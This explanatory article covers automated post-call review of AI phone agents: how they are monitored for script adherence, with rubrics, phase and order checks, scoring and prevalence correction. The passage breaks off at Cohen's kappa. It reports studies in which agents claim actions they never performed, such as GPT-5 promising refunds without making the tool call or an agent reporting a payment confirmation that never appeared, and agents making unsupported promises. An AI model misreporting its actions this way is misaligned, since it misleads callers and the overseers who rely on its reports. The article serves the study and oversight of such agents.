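# Automated post-call review of AI agent conversations: script adherence, miscommunication and off-script behaviour

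## What post-call review is and how it works

An AI phone agent is software that talks with callers on a company's behalf and acts for them in other systems, for example by rebooking a flight, resetting a password or filing a refund. Many of these agents use a speech recogniser to turn the caller's voice into text, a large language model (LLM) to write the reply, and a synthesiser to speak it. Others take in and produce sound directly. The company gives the agent a script, which sets out the exact wording, required steps, conditional rules and prohibitions approved for the call.

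Post-call review scores the conversation after it has ended, using the recording, the transcript and the logs. A second model or classifier, the reviewer, does most of the scoring, and people check part of its work. The review measures adherence, which is how far the agent did what the script requires and avoided what it forbids. It also looks for miscommunication, where one party failed to understand the other, whether or not either of them noticed. Off-script behaviour is any statement or action by the agent that the script does not authorise, including a step left out or taken in the wrong order. Such behaviour is by definition a failure of adherence, but a reviewer often measures adherence by ticking off the required steps. This can miss off-script behaviour, because an agent can complete every step and still say something unauthorised.

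### From sampled calls to every call

Post-call review is older than AI agents. Call centres have long paid people to replay a random sample of human agents' calls and fill in an evaluation form for each. Zweig, Siohan and colleagues (2006), in *Automated Quality Monitoring in the Call Center with ASR and Maximum Entropy*, described the problems with this at IBM's help desks. Listening at least doubled the cost of a call, so a typical centre checked only "a fraction of a percent" of calls, and most of what the listeners heard was ordinary. The sample is still typically less than 5 per cent of calls, according to Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) of Observe.AI, which sells call-analysis software, in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*.

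The IBM system transcribed every call and ranked the calls so that people could listen to the worst ones first. IBM's form had 31 questions, and simple pattern matching could answer 21 of them. For "Did the agent follow the appropriate closing script?" the program searched for "thank you for calling", "anything else" and "service request", and counted any of them as a partial match. Other questions, such as whether the human agent had used all available resources, required knowledge that a phrase search can't provide. A second program, a statistical classifier trained on calls people had already scored, used signs such as hesitations and long silences to estimate the chance that a call was bad.

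On 195 test calls, the combined ranking found about three times as many bad calls (the bottom fifth by human score) as random sampling did for the same amount of listening, as long as people listened to only a small share of the calls. Of the calls the system put in the bottom fifth, 44 per cent belonged there. That was accurate enough for choosing which calls to review, since a person still listened before anyone drew a conclusion, but it would be a poor basis for judging a single call.

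*Your Call May Be Recorded for Automatic Quality-Control* (Park, 2008), also from IBM, goes further and describes a program that rates calls itself. The system trained one classifier for each question on an automotive company's form, combined the answers into a total, and rated the call good if the total cleared a threshold. It was right on 72.7 per cent of 77 test calls, but a program that rated every call good might have done nearly as well, since human reviewers had rated 70 per cent of the training calls good.

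Vendors now offer the same service for AI agents without sampling. In August, 3CLogic (2026), a contact-centre software company, announced a product that scores every call its voice agents handle and verifies that required system actions took place. The announcement gives no accuracy figures. Scoring every call removes sampling error, but any systematic error in the reviewer now affects every call.

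### An invented refund call

In an invented example, an airline's voice agent takes a call from a passenger whose flight the airline has cancelled. The script has five required steps: say that the call is recorded, confirm the caller's name and date of birth, take the booking code, get a clear yes to a refund rather than a voucher, and give a case number before closing. The agent completes all five in order.

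During the call, the agent promises the money in 5 days, but under the airline's refund policy, a separate document, it can take up to 20. When the caller spells out the booking code, R4TBQ9, the agent's speech recogniser writes R4TDQ9. The agent never reads the code back, and the refund form accepts any valid code without comparing names, so the agent files the request against another passenger's booking. The caller, who has no way of knowing about either fault, thanks the agent warmly and hangs up.

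| | Transcript | Audio | Tool log | Policy and booking records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five required steps | Shows all five | Confirms the spoken words | Shows the refund request only | Not needed |
| Promise of 5 days | Shows the promise, but not that it is wrong | The same | Nothing | The policy says up to 20 days |
| B taken for D | Shows D | Holds the B, if the line was clear | Shows D | Lists R4TDQ9 under another name |
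| Warm thanks | Shows the words | Adds the tone | Nothing | Nothing |

The tool log records what the agent did in other systems during the call. Comparing it with the transcript is a good way to catch an agent that claimed to have issued a refund but never did. This comparison can't catch the wrong letter, because the D in both records came from the same speech recogniser. It can't catch the promise either. The transcript records the promise correctly, but a reviewer that has the script's five steps and not the refund policy has no reason to flag it.

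### The steps of a review

A review can use only the records the company kept of the call. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) describes such records in unusual detail. It presents a test suite, built at the software company ServiceNow, in which simulated callers phone voice agents in settings such as an airline's service desk. The agent's log holds the transcribed caller turns (a turn is one party's uninterrupted contribution), the language model's replies, and each tool call with its parameters and response. The speech software keeps a separate log of the text sent to the synthesiser. That text can be shorter than what the model wrote, because a caller who interrupts cuts off the rest. A reviewer that works from the model's text alone may therefore conclude that the agent gave a warning the caller never heard. The logs come from independent components and get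 out of sync, so one caller turn sometimes registers as two, and the software has to merge the logs into a single timeline.

The test suite also logs what the simulated caller meant to say. Companies have no such log for real calls. The closest substitute is the recording, which is a reason to keep the audio as well as the transcript. Real calls also lack a correct outcome defined in advance. In the tests, a program compares the final state of the database with an expected state that the designers set beforehand. For the refund call, nobody recorded beforehand that booking R4TBQ9 should be refunded.

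The next step is to produce a transcript that assigns each turn to its speaker. This was easy for Park because the call centre's internet telephony kept agent and caller on separate channels. Speaker labels matter because, in Park's example, the word "appreciate" near the end of a call may indicate a solved problem, but only if the customer said it. With an AI agent built around a language model, the agent's half of the transcript exists as text before it is spoken. Agents that produce sound directly leave no such text, so the reviewer must rely on a transcription made afterwards. Even where the text exists, the speech synthesiser can garble a digit, so Bogavelli and colleagues had an audio-capable model compare the agent's recorded speech with the intended words.

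Some systems then divide the call into phases, runs of consecutive turns that each correspond to one required item of the script. Park's program marked out greeting, question, resolution, follow-up and closing sections, among others, and used their presence and length as evidence. For example, a follow-up appointment near the end suggested that the problem was still open. LLM reviewers can work without dividing the call. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) includes templates from Dialpad, a business-phone company, that combine the whole transcript with questions of the form "did the agent carry out this step?". Both methods can miss what the agent says outside the script. The 5-day promise belongs to none of the five steps, so a review that only checks for those steps does not cover it.

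The rubric is the written list of criteria that the reviewer applies. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes Dialpad's test of AI agents on simulated support conversations. LLM reviewers decided whether the agent completed the task and whether it claimed an action that never happened. They also rated workflow adherence, tool use, compliance with prohibitions, communication and efficiency from 1 to 5. Before this review, a plain program checked the tool log to see whether the agent called every required tool, whether it recovered if it called a tool it had not been offered, and whether the conversation ended. One small model, Ministral-8B, passed these checks in 86.8 per cent of conversations, but the five LLM reviewers passed it in only 6.6 to 17.0 per cent. The reviewers differed in strictness,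 but all of them found many problems that the program could not detect. The refund call would pass the program's checks, since the agent called the right tool and the call ended normally.

*MTVA-Bench* (2026), another test suite for voice agents, splits grading into three parts. Code checks the tool calls and their arguments. One LLM judges what code cannot determine from the arguments, and may report up to five rule violations that no written criterion covers. A second LLM rates the conversation from the transcript alone, without knowing the goal or the task score. The parts are separate because, in a single prompt, a fluent transcript starts to sway the verdict on the tool calls. If that holds for live calls, the warm thanks at the end of the refund call could mislead the reviewer.

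To turn the answers into a score, a company can add them up, as Park did, or require each important measure to clear its own threshold. Bogavelli and colleagues use thresholds because an average can hide a major failure. The refund call, with five good steps and one bad promise, averages well but fails under the stricter rule, provided the rubric includes a question about the promise.

Calls that fall below the threshold go to human reviewers. IBM's interface showed reviewers the recording beside the automatically completed form and let them correct the answers. The need for human review has to be judged separately for each criterion. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human raters on telecom and retail voice-agent calls, and found that reliability depended on the metric and on how they set up the evaluation.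 Reviewers who see only flagged calls will not find faults in calls that the automated review wrongly passed, so it is still useful to check a random sample of the calls that passed.

### Why review after the call

A live agent has to answer quickly, or the caller may think the line has gone dead. Bogavelli and colleagues found that, among agents that chain a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser, the three most accurate averaged more than 5 seconds on turns that involved a tool call. Two others averaged less than 2.7 seconds but were less accurate. Because of delay and cost, Laskar and colleagues limited the open-weight models they tested as agents to fewer than 20 billion parameters, but used larger models as judges. A post-call reviewer has no caller waiting, so it can take a minute, run several times, or consult the full refund policy.

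Post-call review also covers the whole conversation, along with the tool log of what the agent finally did. A reviewer can see that the agent corrected a fourth-turn mistake on the ninth turn, or that the caller asked for the refund date again and got a different answer. A live check on the fourth turn runs too early to detect either.

By the time anyone reviews a call, the harm may already have happened. In the refund call, the request is by then on a stranger's booking and the caller expects money within the week. The airline can still reverse the request and ring the caller back, so a review the same evening is much more useful than one at the end of the month. For a payment that nobody can recall, or medical advice that the caller has already followed, even a prompt review may come too late. The two approaches can use the same software. Park's scorer, for example, was designed to run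 during a call as well, showing the human agent an estimated score.

### Four kinds of reviewer

The reviewer can be any of several kinds of program. Keyword rules search the transcript for phrases. A trained classifier learns from calls that people have scored. A decision model answers a question by choosing from a fixed set of answers, and it gives a probability for each answer. It needs no training on the company's own calls. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted with the rules and the transcript, and it can write out its reasons.

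| Reviewer | Input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | Transcript and a phrase list | Match or no match | Very little per call; staff time to maintain the list |
| Trained classifier | Transcript features and timings; scored calls for training | A class or a probability | Little per call; hundreds of scored calls to begin with |
| Decision model | Transcript, question and allowed answers | One answer, with a probability for each option | $0.09 to $0.23 per 1,000 requests |
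| LLM judge | Rules and transcript, often with tool log and policy | Verdict, scores and written reasons | $0.29 to $1.73 per 1,000 requests |

The prices come from Laskar and colleagues, who ran three commercial decision models and five of the cheaper commercial LLMs on the same classification tasks. At one request per call, a million calls would cost $90 with the cheapest decision model and $1,730 with the most expensive of those LLMs. Both sums are far less than the wages of people listening to the same calls, so price alone seldom determines the choice. Larger, stronger LLMs, which a company might want for difficult calls, cost more.

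On the refund call, keyword rules would find the recording notice and the closing phrase and report success. A rule could catch refund promises other than 20 days, but only if someone had thought of that particular mistake. A classifier like IBM's would probably rate the call highly, since it has no long silences or hesitations. Those signs came from human agents, who tend to falter when they are lost, whereas a synthetic voice can give a wrong date without hesitating.

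A decision model or an LLM judge could catch the promise, given the policy and a question about it. The decision model returns something like "no, 0.94", and a human reviewer then has to find the passage. An LLM judge can point to the turn and quote the policy beside it. The LLM reviewers that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues studied return a yes or no, a confidence from 0 to 100, and coaching notes on strengths and weaknesses.

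Companies can also combine them. Laskar and colleagues suggest accepting a decision model's classification when its probability is high (they tested a cut-off of 0.9) and sending the rest to a stronger model. This saves money on easy questions, but it works only if the rubric contains the right questions. Suppose the airline's rubric includes the question "Did the agent tell the caller when the refund would arrive?" A good decision model would correctly answer yes with high confidence, so the call would never reach the stronger model.

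## Turning a script into checks and scores

A reviewer can't score most of the instructions in a company's agent script as written. "Be helpful about refunds" is too vague to check, but a reviewer can check whether the agent followed "state the refund amount before filing the request". Someone has to turn each instruction into a question with a definite answer, work out which records contain that answer, and choose how to combine the answers.

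### Types of rule

*COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a set of simulated customer conversations for testing LLM judges. It sorts a company's instructions into three types. Universal rules, such as showing empathy, apply throughout the call. Workflow rules are the steps for one kind of request, such as booking a flight. Conditional rules pair a trigger with an action, such as transferring the call immediately if the caller asks for a human agent.

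Universal, workflow and conditional rules need different checks. A universal rule must be checked on every agent turn, since one rude turn breaks it. A workflow rule applies in one part of the call, but the reviewer must first work out which workflow the caller needed. For a conditional rule, the reviewer must judge whether the trigger occurred and whether the agent then acted. Callers rarely use the script's words for the trigger, so a search for "human agent" would miss a request such as "Is there anyone there I can actually talk to?"

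Yang and colleagues label each agent turn with the rule that governs it and whether the turn violates that rule. If a caller asks for a human and the agent responds with another question, the label is "transfer on request, violated". Naming the rule shows a human reviewer what to check and reveals when a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. But each label can name only one rule, so a turn that skips a disclosure and also makes a false promise counts as one violation. When the agent omits required words, the label has to go on the turn where the agent should have said them.

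Some duties span several turns. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which catalogues the policies in a public test suite rule by rule, describes a telecom procedure for overdue bills. The agent may send a payment request only for a bill it has confirmed as overdue, may take the payment only after the caller accepts, and must then check that the bill shows as paid. Software that vets each action before it runs cannot enforce that final check, because the duty arises after the payment, but a post-call reviewer can look for it in the tool log. Nearly every rule in the same company's troubleshooting manual follows the pattern of diagnosis, fix and re-test. On some calls the agent changes nothing in the company's systems, so the reviewer depends mainly on the transcript.

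A company can have an LLM draft the questions. *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) describes how Yellow.ai, which sells customer-service agents, does this to test them in simulated conversations. The LLM reads the plain-language requirements and writes test cases, each with a list of pass criteria. One criterion is that the agent looks up the product details before asking why the customer wants to cancel. The LLM judge may count an action only if it appears in the tool log, whatever the agent implied. Agents with up to five steps averaged 23 test cases and those with ten or more averaged 112, because the cases also have to cover branches and tool failures. Staff reviewed and edited the cases before use.

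A criterion must also specify how literally to apply the script. In one simulated insurance call from Yang and colleagues, the agent had to read back "the exact timeframe" of the documents the caller wanted. The caller had asked for "this year's policy term", and the agent repeated that phrase. GPT-5, acting as judge, marked a violation because the agent gave no calendar dates, but the reference label, set by the program that generated the conversation, was "compliant". The rule alone supports either reading. A company may want a legal notice read word for word but accept a paraphrase elsewhere, and the rubric should state which applies.

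### Phases, questions and answers

A reviewer usually has to look at several turns together to decide whether the agent completed a step. *INSURE-Dial* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) uses calls in which an AI agent phones a US health insurer to check a patient's pharmacy benefits. The phases of a call include identifying the patient and asking whether the plan is active. The agent then asks, for each of up to two drugs, whether the plan covers it, whether restrictions apply and what the patient pays.

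The record for each phase has a span S, which gives its first and last turn, or is empty if the phase never took place. The ask flag A is true if the right party asked for the information. The answer flag B is true if the other party gave it. Usually the agent asks and the insurer's representative answers, but they swap roles when identifying the patient. A program then computes two verdicts:

- **Information compliance** = B and S
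- **Procedural compliance** = A and B and S

Information compliance means that the required information came out explicitly. Procedural compliance means that someone also asked for it first.

If the representative mentions that the plan is active before the agent has asked, B is true and the span is valid, so the phase passes on information. But A is false, so it fails on procedure. An agent that reads out a patient's member ID before the representative asks for it gets the same two verdicts. The cases are very different, because the representative only saved the agent a question, while the agent gave a patient's details to someone who had not asked for them.

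Yang and colleagues' test set treats a similar case differently. A caller who wants copies of policy documents asks, "Could you email those to me?" The script requires the agent to ask whether the caller prefers email or text message, but the agent skips that question and asks for the email address. The reference label is "compliant" because the caller had already chosen, whereas the step would fail under the ask-first test. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge in *INSURE-Dial* that their treatment of volunteered information is one interpretation and that other organisations may differ.

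Which test to use depends on what the question is for. Making callers repeat that they want an email helps nobody. But a passenger who opens with "I just want my money back" has not clearly chosen a refund over a voucher if the agent never mentioned the voucher. In that case, the question protects the passenger by presenting both options, so the procedural test is the right one.

Later phases become "not applicable" when a precondition fails. If the insurer finds no record of the patient, the coverage and drug phases do not apply. If the plan is inactive, none of the drug phases apply, and if the plan does not cover a drug, the questions about restrictions and price do not apply. The call passes if every applicable phase passes. This prevents an agent from losing marks for sensibly ending a call when there is nothing left to ask. However, an early mistake by the reviewer can affect the scoring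 of many later phases. For example, a reviewer that misreads "active" as "inactive" removes every drug phase from the score, along with any violations in them.

### Checking the order

An agent can ask and get an answer in every phase and still discuss a patient's coverage before anyone has established who the patient is. The formal method behind the phase scheme addresses this ordering problem. *All Required, In Order* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) calls the method Obligatory-Information Phase Structured Compliance Evaluation (OIP-SCE).

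The reviewer fills in one row per phase. The row records whether this call required the phase, which other phases must finish before it, and a pass or fail with a quotation as evidence. It also holds two turn numbers: s, where the phase first started, and e, where the phase first met its criteria. A call passes only if both of these conditions hold:

- **Coverage:** every required phase passed.
- **OrderSafe:** wherever phase i must finish before phase j for safety's sake, e(i) < s(j), or phase j never started.

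Both scores are needed because Coverage alone would pass a call that completed every step in a dangerous order. OrderSafe alone would miss an omitted final step, since a step that never starts can't start too early. The method keeps each step's earliest start even if the agent later repeats the step properly, so disclosing information before checking identity still counts as an error if the agent then checks identity and discloses it again.

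In a real insurance call that the paper works through, every required phase passed, but the call failed because it didn't meet OrderSafe, which requires the identity phase to finish before the coverage phase starts. The coverage phase started at turn 42, and the identity phase finished at turn 52. The check is strict, because only the agent's question came too early. The representative did not confirm the coverage until turn 81, long after the identity check. A company concerned about disclosures rather than questions would have to define the start of the coverage phase differently.

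Kulkarni and colleagues advise marking only a small share of the rules about the order of steps as critical, perhaps 10 per cent, so that a call does not fail because of ordinary back-and-forth. A doctor taking a history, for example, can ask about smoking before or after asking about pets, but must screen for warning signs such as coughing blood before proposing tests. In Kulkarni and colleagues' own insurance example, however, at least a third of the order rules are critical.

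As a compromise, the method also lets a company require the agent to acknowledge information the caller has volunteered, and the phase finishes at that acknowledgement. In the email case, "You'd like those by email, so which address should I use?" would be enough.

The paper demonstrates all this on two conversations, the insurance call and a staged doctor-patient interview. It does not measure how accurately a reviewer fills in the rows, though recording a start or finish a few turns off can reverse the OrderSafe verdict.

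### Five ways of going off script

Coverage and OrderSafe check only the listed phases, so they miss some off-script behaviour. Sorting off-script behaviour into classes is useful mainly because different classes require different records.

| Class | Example from an airline call | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The agent never asks for the date of birth | Script and transcript; tool log if the missing step is an action |
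| Wrong order | The agent files the refund before the caller agrees | Script, plus transcript and tool log on one timeline |
| Wrong content | The agent quotes a fee of €40 when the booking system returned €60 | Tool log for facts from a tool; policy text for rules |
| Unauthorised addition | The agent offers a free upgrade | Full script and policy text; tool log if the agent also booked it |
| Claimed action not performed | The agent says it has emailed a receipt, but it has not | Tool log |

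An agent can omit a large part of a procedure. Chaitanya and Gundakaram found several common failures in 35 of Yellow.ai's agents, including "step collapsing", in which the agent jumps to the end of a procedure, for instance by passing the caller to a human without trying any of the self-service steps.

Checking whether steps happened in the right order often requires the tool log's timestamps. For irreversible actions such as refunds and cancellations, Bogavelli and colleagues have their LLM judge check that the agent paused to get the caller's agreement after looking things up and before making the change. The transcript may show that the caller agreed, but the reviewer needs the log to tell whether the agent had already issued the refund.

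To catch wrong content, *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) checks what the agent said about the rules against the policy text and, separately, the data it reported against what its tools returned. It also judges the agent's actions separately from its statements about policy, which is useful because an agent can describe a rule wrongly and still apply it correctly.

Unauthorised additions are the hardest class to define. Conversations are full of unscripted remarks, most of them harmless, and a reviewer that flagged them all would be useless. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) has a workable category, "a promise, a date or a credit that no record supports". A reviewer can list the agent's commitments and look for the source of each. *FAMA* (2026), which classifies the failures of tool-using agents, has a narrower category, commitments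 that contradict policy. If no policy covers callbacks, an unsupported promise to call back within the hour fits only the first category.

An agent's claim to have done something is easier to test because it can be checked against the tool log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) calls a false claim of this kind an overclaim. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5, acting as an airline agent, repeatedly promised an action after the customer confirmed it and then never made the tool call. The transcript of such a conversation can look faultless. False claims can also lead to real actions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test booking in which the agent reported a payment confirmation that never appeared in its tool output, then created calendar events from reservation details it had never seen.

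### Weighted and all-required scores

A company that adds up the answers can give the important steps more weight. Here is a call in which the agent skips the identity check:

| Step | Weight | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 1 | 1 |
| Identity check | 3 | 0 |
| Terms | 3 | 3 |
| Confirmation | 2 | 2 |
| Close | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **7** |

With a pass mark of 70 per cent, the call passes, although the agent may have discussed the account with a stranger. Raising the mark to 80 per cent would fail this call but still pass a call with no confirmation. Giving the identity check more weight also helps, but the company can't do that for every important step. At a 70 per cent mark, a missing step fails a call by itself only if it carries more than 30 per cent of the total weight, and at most three steps can carry that much.

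An all-required score is 1 if the agent passes every check and 0 otherwise. Cao and colleagues, who argue for this kind of score, tested agents on simulated retail conversations. A conversation counted as a success only if the agent completed the task and passed six checks on its conduct. Adding the checks lowered GPT-5's success rate from 79 to 58 per cent. Mistral-Large-3 fell from 68 to 16 per cent and Kimi-K2-Thinking from 61 to 27, which put Kimi-K2-Thinking ahead of Mistral-Large-3.

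GPT-5 judged all the conversations, including its own. When the researchers reviewed 131 airline conversations in which the agent completed the task but failed a check, they confirmed 94 to 95 per cent of the failures. This review could not show how many violations the judge had missed.

In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) represent the script as a graph of steps and give a conversation 0 if any tool call is missing, extra or out of order. In their loan example, an agent that skips the risk assessment and approves the loan scores 0, even though it has completed four of the five steps and given the customer what they wanted. Penalising extra calls catches unauthorised actions that a list of required steps would miss, but it does not catch spoken promises, which leave no tool call. When the sequence is right, the score is the share of parameters that are correct. If the airline's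 refund form had five fields, an agent that got only the booking code wrong would score 80 per cent for refunding a stranger's booking.

All-required scoring counts a missed greeting as much as a missed identity check. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest grading violations by risk. A reasonable compromise is to fail any call that misses one of a few critical checks, such as identity or consent, and to use a weighted score for the rest.

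### How small errors multiply

All-required scoring also compounds the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose a script has ten steps and the reviewer judges each one correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it judges all ten correctly in about 60 per cent of calls (0.95¹⁰).

If the agent did everything right, one mistaken "no" from the reviewer still fails the call under the all-required rule, so the reviewer would fail about 40 per cent of such calls. With ten equally weighted checks and a 70 per cent pass mark, the same call fails only if the reviewer makes at least four mistakes, which happens about once in a thousand calls. If the agent skipped the identity check, however, the all-required rule fails the call about 97 per cent of the time. The weighted score nearly always passes it, because up to three checks can fail, whether through the agent's error or the reviewer's.

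To judge all ten steps correctly in 95 per cent of calls, the reviewer would need to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time on each step. Using fewer critical checks is easier. With three, a reviewer that is right 95 per cent of the time on each check would wrongly fail about 14 per cent of compliant calls.

Errors are seldom fully independent, since a poor phone connection can cause several wrong verdicts in the same call. At 95 per cent accuracy per step, the share of calls with all ten verdicts correct could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if no two errors fall in the same call, to 95 per cent, if errors always fall together. Still, multiplying the per-step accuracies, as if errors were independent, can come close. In *INSURE-Dial*, Kulkarni and colleagues use this calculation to explain why a model that located 73 per cent of phases exactly got every phase right in only 4 per cent of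 real calls.

### Why the refund call scores 10 out of 10

Even a reviewer that made no mistakes would pass the refund call. The agent completed all five of the airline's steps in order, so if the steps have weights of 1, 3, 3, 2 and 1, it scores 10 out of 10. It also passes the all-required rule.

The promise of 5 days doesn't lower the agent's score, because no item on the checklist covers dates. The wrong booking also goes undetected, even though the checklist has an item for the code. The agent asked for a code, the caller gave one, and the phase has a valid span. A, B and S are therefore all true, and the phase passes on both information and procedure. The check doesn't test whether the agent used the right code.

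Two more questions would change the result: one to catch the false promise ("Did the agent state a date, amount or entitlement that the refund policy does not support?") and one to catch the wrong booking ("Does the name on the booking match the caller's?"). Either error should fail the call on its own, because if the first question were only a one-point item added to the other ten, the call would still score 91 per cent despite the false promise.

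The airline might also want to check whether the agent read the code back before filing, but it would first have to add the read-back to the script. Bogavelli and colleagues tell their judge not to invent disclosure duties that the policy does not impose, and it would be just as unfair to fail an agent for skipping a step that isn't in its script.

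## What flag rates say when serious failures are rare

Suppose the airline adds the two missing questions to its rubric and runs the reviewer on 100,000 calls. The agent committed a serious violation, such as refunding a stranger's booking, in 500 of them, a prevalence of 0.5 per cent. The reviewer flags 85 per cent of those 500 calls (its recall) and 3 per cent of the compliant calls (its false alarm rate). The figures are invented, but many companies would be pleased with such a reviewer.

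| | Serious violation | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 425 | 2,985 | 3,410 |
| Passed | 75 | 96,515 | 96,590 |
| **Total** | **500** | **99,500** | **100,000** |

The automated reviewer flags 3.4 per cent of all calls, almost seven times the true rate of violations. Of its 3,410 flags, 425 are real violations, a precision of about 12 per cent. A human reviewer checking the flagged calls will find nothing seriously wrong in about seven out of eight.

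### Why false alarms dominate

With π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false alarm rate, the general formulas are:

- **Flag rate** = rπ + f(1 − π)
- **Precision** = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Epidemiologists use the same formulas for diagnostic tests, as in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. In the airline's case, false alarms far outnumber real violations because there are 199 compliant calls for every call with a violation. Raising recall to 100 per cent would increase precision only to 14 per cent, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.3 per cent would increase it to 59 per cent.

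Precision also depends heavily on the calls used to measure it. On a test set in which a third of the calls contain violations, this reviewer would have a precision of 93 per cent. A buyer who sees that figure in a brochure learns little about the reviewer's precision on live traffic.

Pinterest has this problem with rare policy violations. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how an LLM labels a daily sample of the site's content. They point out that when 0.1 per cent of content violates policy, a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent makes about half of all detections false. They therefore tune their prompts to minimise false alarms while maintaining a minimum recall.

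The flag rate is also a poor guide to trends. If serious violations doubled to 1 per cent of calls, the airline's flag rate would rise only from 3.4 to 3.8 per cent. A rise in the false alarm rate from 3.0 to 3.4 per cent, perhaps after an update to the model behind the reviewer, would produce the same increase. When Pinterest's measured rate jumps, staff rerun the labelling on the same items and have experts check the most influential detections before accepting the change as real.

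### Correcting the flag rate

A company that knows its reviewer's recall and false alarm rate can work backwards to the prevalence. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for disease screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. Rearranging the flag-rate formula gives:

π = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

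The subtraction removes the flags that would appear if no call contained a violation, and the division scales up what remains. For the airline, (3.41 − 3) / (85 − 3) = 0.41 / 82, which gives the correct 0.5 per cent. The formula cannot be used if recall equals the false alarm rate, because the reviewer then flags good and bad calls equally often and its flags carry no information.

When the problem is common, the correction may barely change the estimate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied it to a classifier for security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1 per cent of packages, and the corrected figure was 26.5 per cent, even though the false alarm rate was almost 6 per cent.

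When failures are rare, an error of half a percentage point in the assumed false alarm rate can move the corrected estimate by more than the entire prevalence. Suppose the airline assumes a false alarm rate of 3 per cent, but the real rate is 2.5 per cent. The reviewer now raises about 2,488 false alarms, and the flag rate is 2.91 per cent. The correction gives (2.91 − 3) / 82, or about −0.1 per cent, which is impossible. If the real rate is 3.5 per cent, the same formula gives 1.1 per cent, more than double the true prevalence.

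Negative estimates are easy to recognise as wrong, but some analysts replace them with zero. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a paper on faults in industrial machines, does this. A dashboard that did the same would show no serious violations in a batch that contained 500.

Early COVID-19 antibody surveys had the same difficulty. In Santa Clara County, California, the survey team's updated unweighted estimate was that 1.2 per cent of people had been infected. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports that one reanalysis gave a range of 0 to 2.1 per cent, even though the best estimate of the test's false alarm rate was only 0.5 per cent. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) criticise the usual correction for treating a test's accuracy as known, when researchers have to estimate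 it from data.

Lee and colleagues' confidence interval includes that uncertainty, but it can be very wide. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected an automated judge's estimates of how often different peer reviewers' comments were similar. It measured the judge's false alarm rate on 94 pairs, and the judge got three wrong, a rate of 3.2 per cent. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 9 per cent.

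### What a human sample adds

Suppose the airline's staff instead listen to a random 2 per cent of calls. Those 2,000 calls would contain about 10 of the 500 serious violations. The automated reviewer catches far more, 425, but somebody has to check 3,410 flagged calls to find them.

The random sample is much better for measuring prevalence. Ten violations in 2,000 calls put the rate between about 0.2 and 0.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, with no assumption about the automated reviewer. People would need to label about 3,100 random calls to get a margin of 0.25 percentage points either way. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, the same margin would require about 27,000 labelled compliant calls just to establish the false alarm rate.

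Lee and colleagues find that the correction compares best with using human labels alone when the true rate is near 50 per cent and the judge is accurate. They tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was good enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. One judge was good enough on an easier benchmark.

The airline can also combine the two sources. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, study a method called prediction-powered inference, whose tuned version is:

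estimate = violation rate in the human sample + λ × (flag rate in all calls − flag rate in the sample)

If the sample has too few flagged calls, it probably has too few violations too, so the estimate goes up. The weight λ depends on how closely flags track violations, and the best value for the airline's reviewer is about 0.12. If the human sample has a violation rate of 0.4 per cent and a flag rate of 2.9 per cent, and the flag rate for all calls is 3.4 per cent, the estimate rises by 0.12 × 0.5 percentage points to 0.46 per cent.

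Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. With the airline's figures, however, its variance is only about 10 per cent lower than that of an estimate from the human sample alone, because so few flags are correct.

It also needs human labels from a random sample of the same traffic. Rogan–Gladen does not, so a company could calibrate on an older set of calls or one with extra violations, provided the reviewer's recall and false alarm rate are the same there as on live calls. That is doubtful if the extra violations are more obvious than real ones.

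The assumption is especially risky when a company compares two agents. If a new agent's phrasing raises the false alarm rate from 3 to 3.5 per cent, the old correction will show violations doubling even though the true rate hasn't changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example. On biology exam questions, LLM judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for another. Using the same correction for both models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse.

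### Accuracy, agreement and Cohen's kappa

The airline's reviewer gives the right verdict on 96.9 per cent of calls. A program that passed every call without reading it would be right on 99.5 per cent, so it would have higher accuracy despite finding no failures. Raw agreement between two human reviewers has the same weakness as accuracy, since two people who pass nearly every call will almost always agree.

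Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them flags:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

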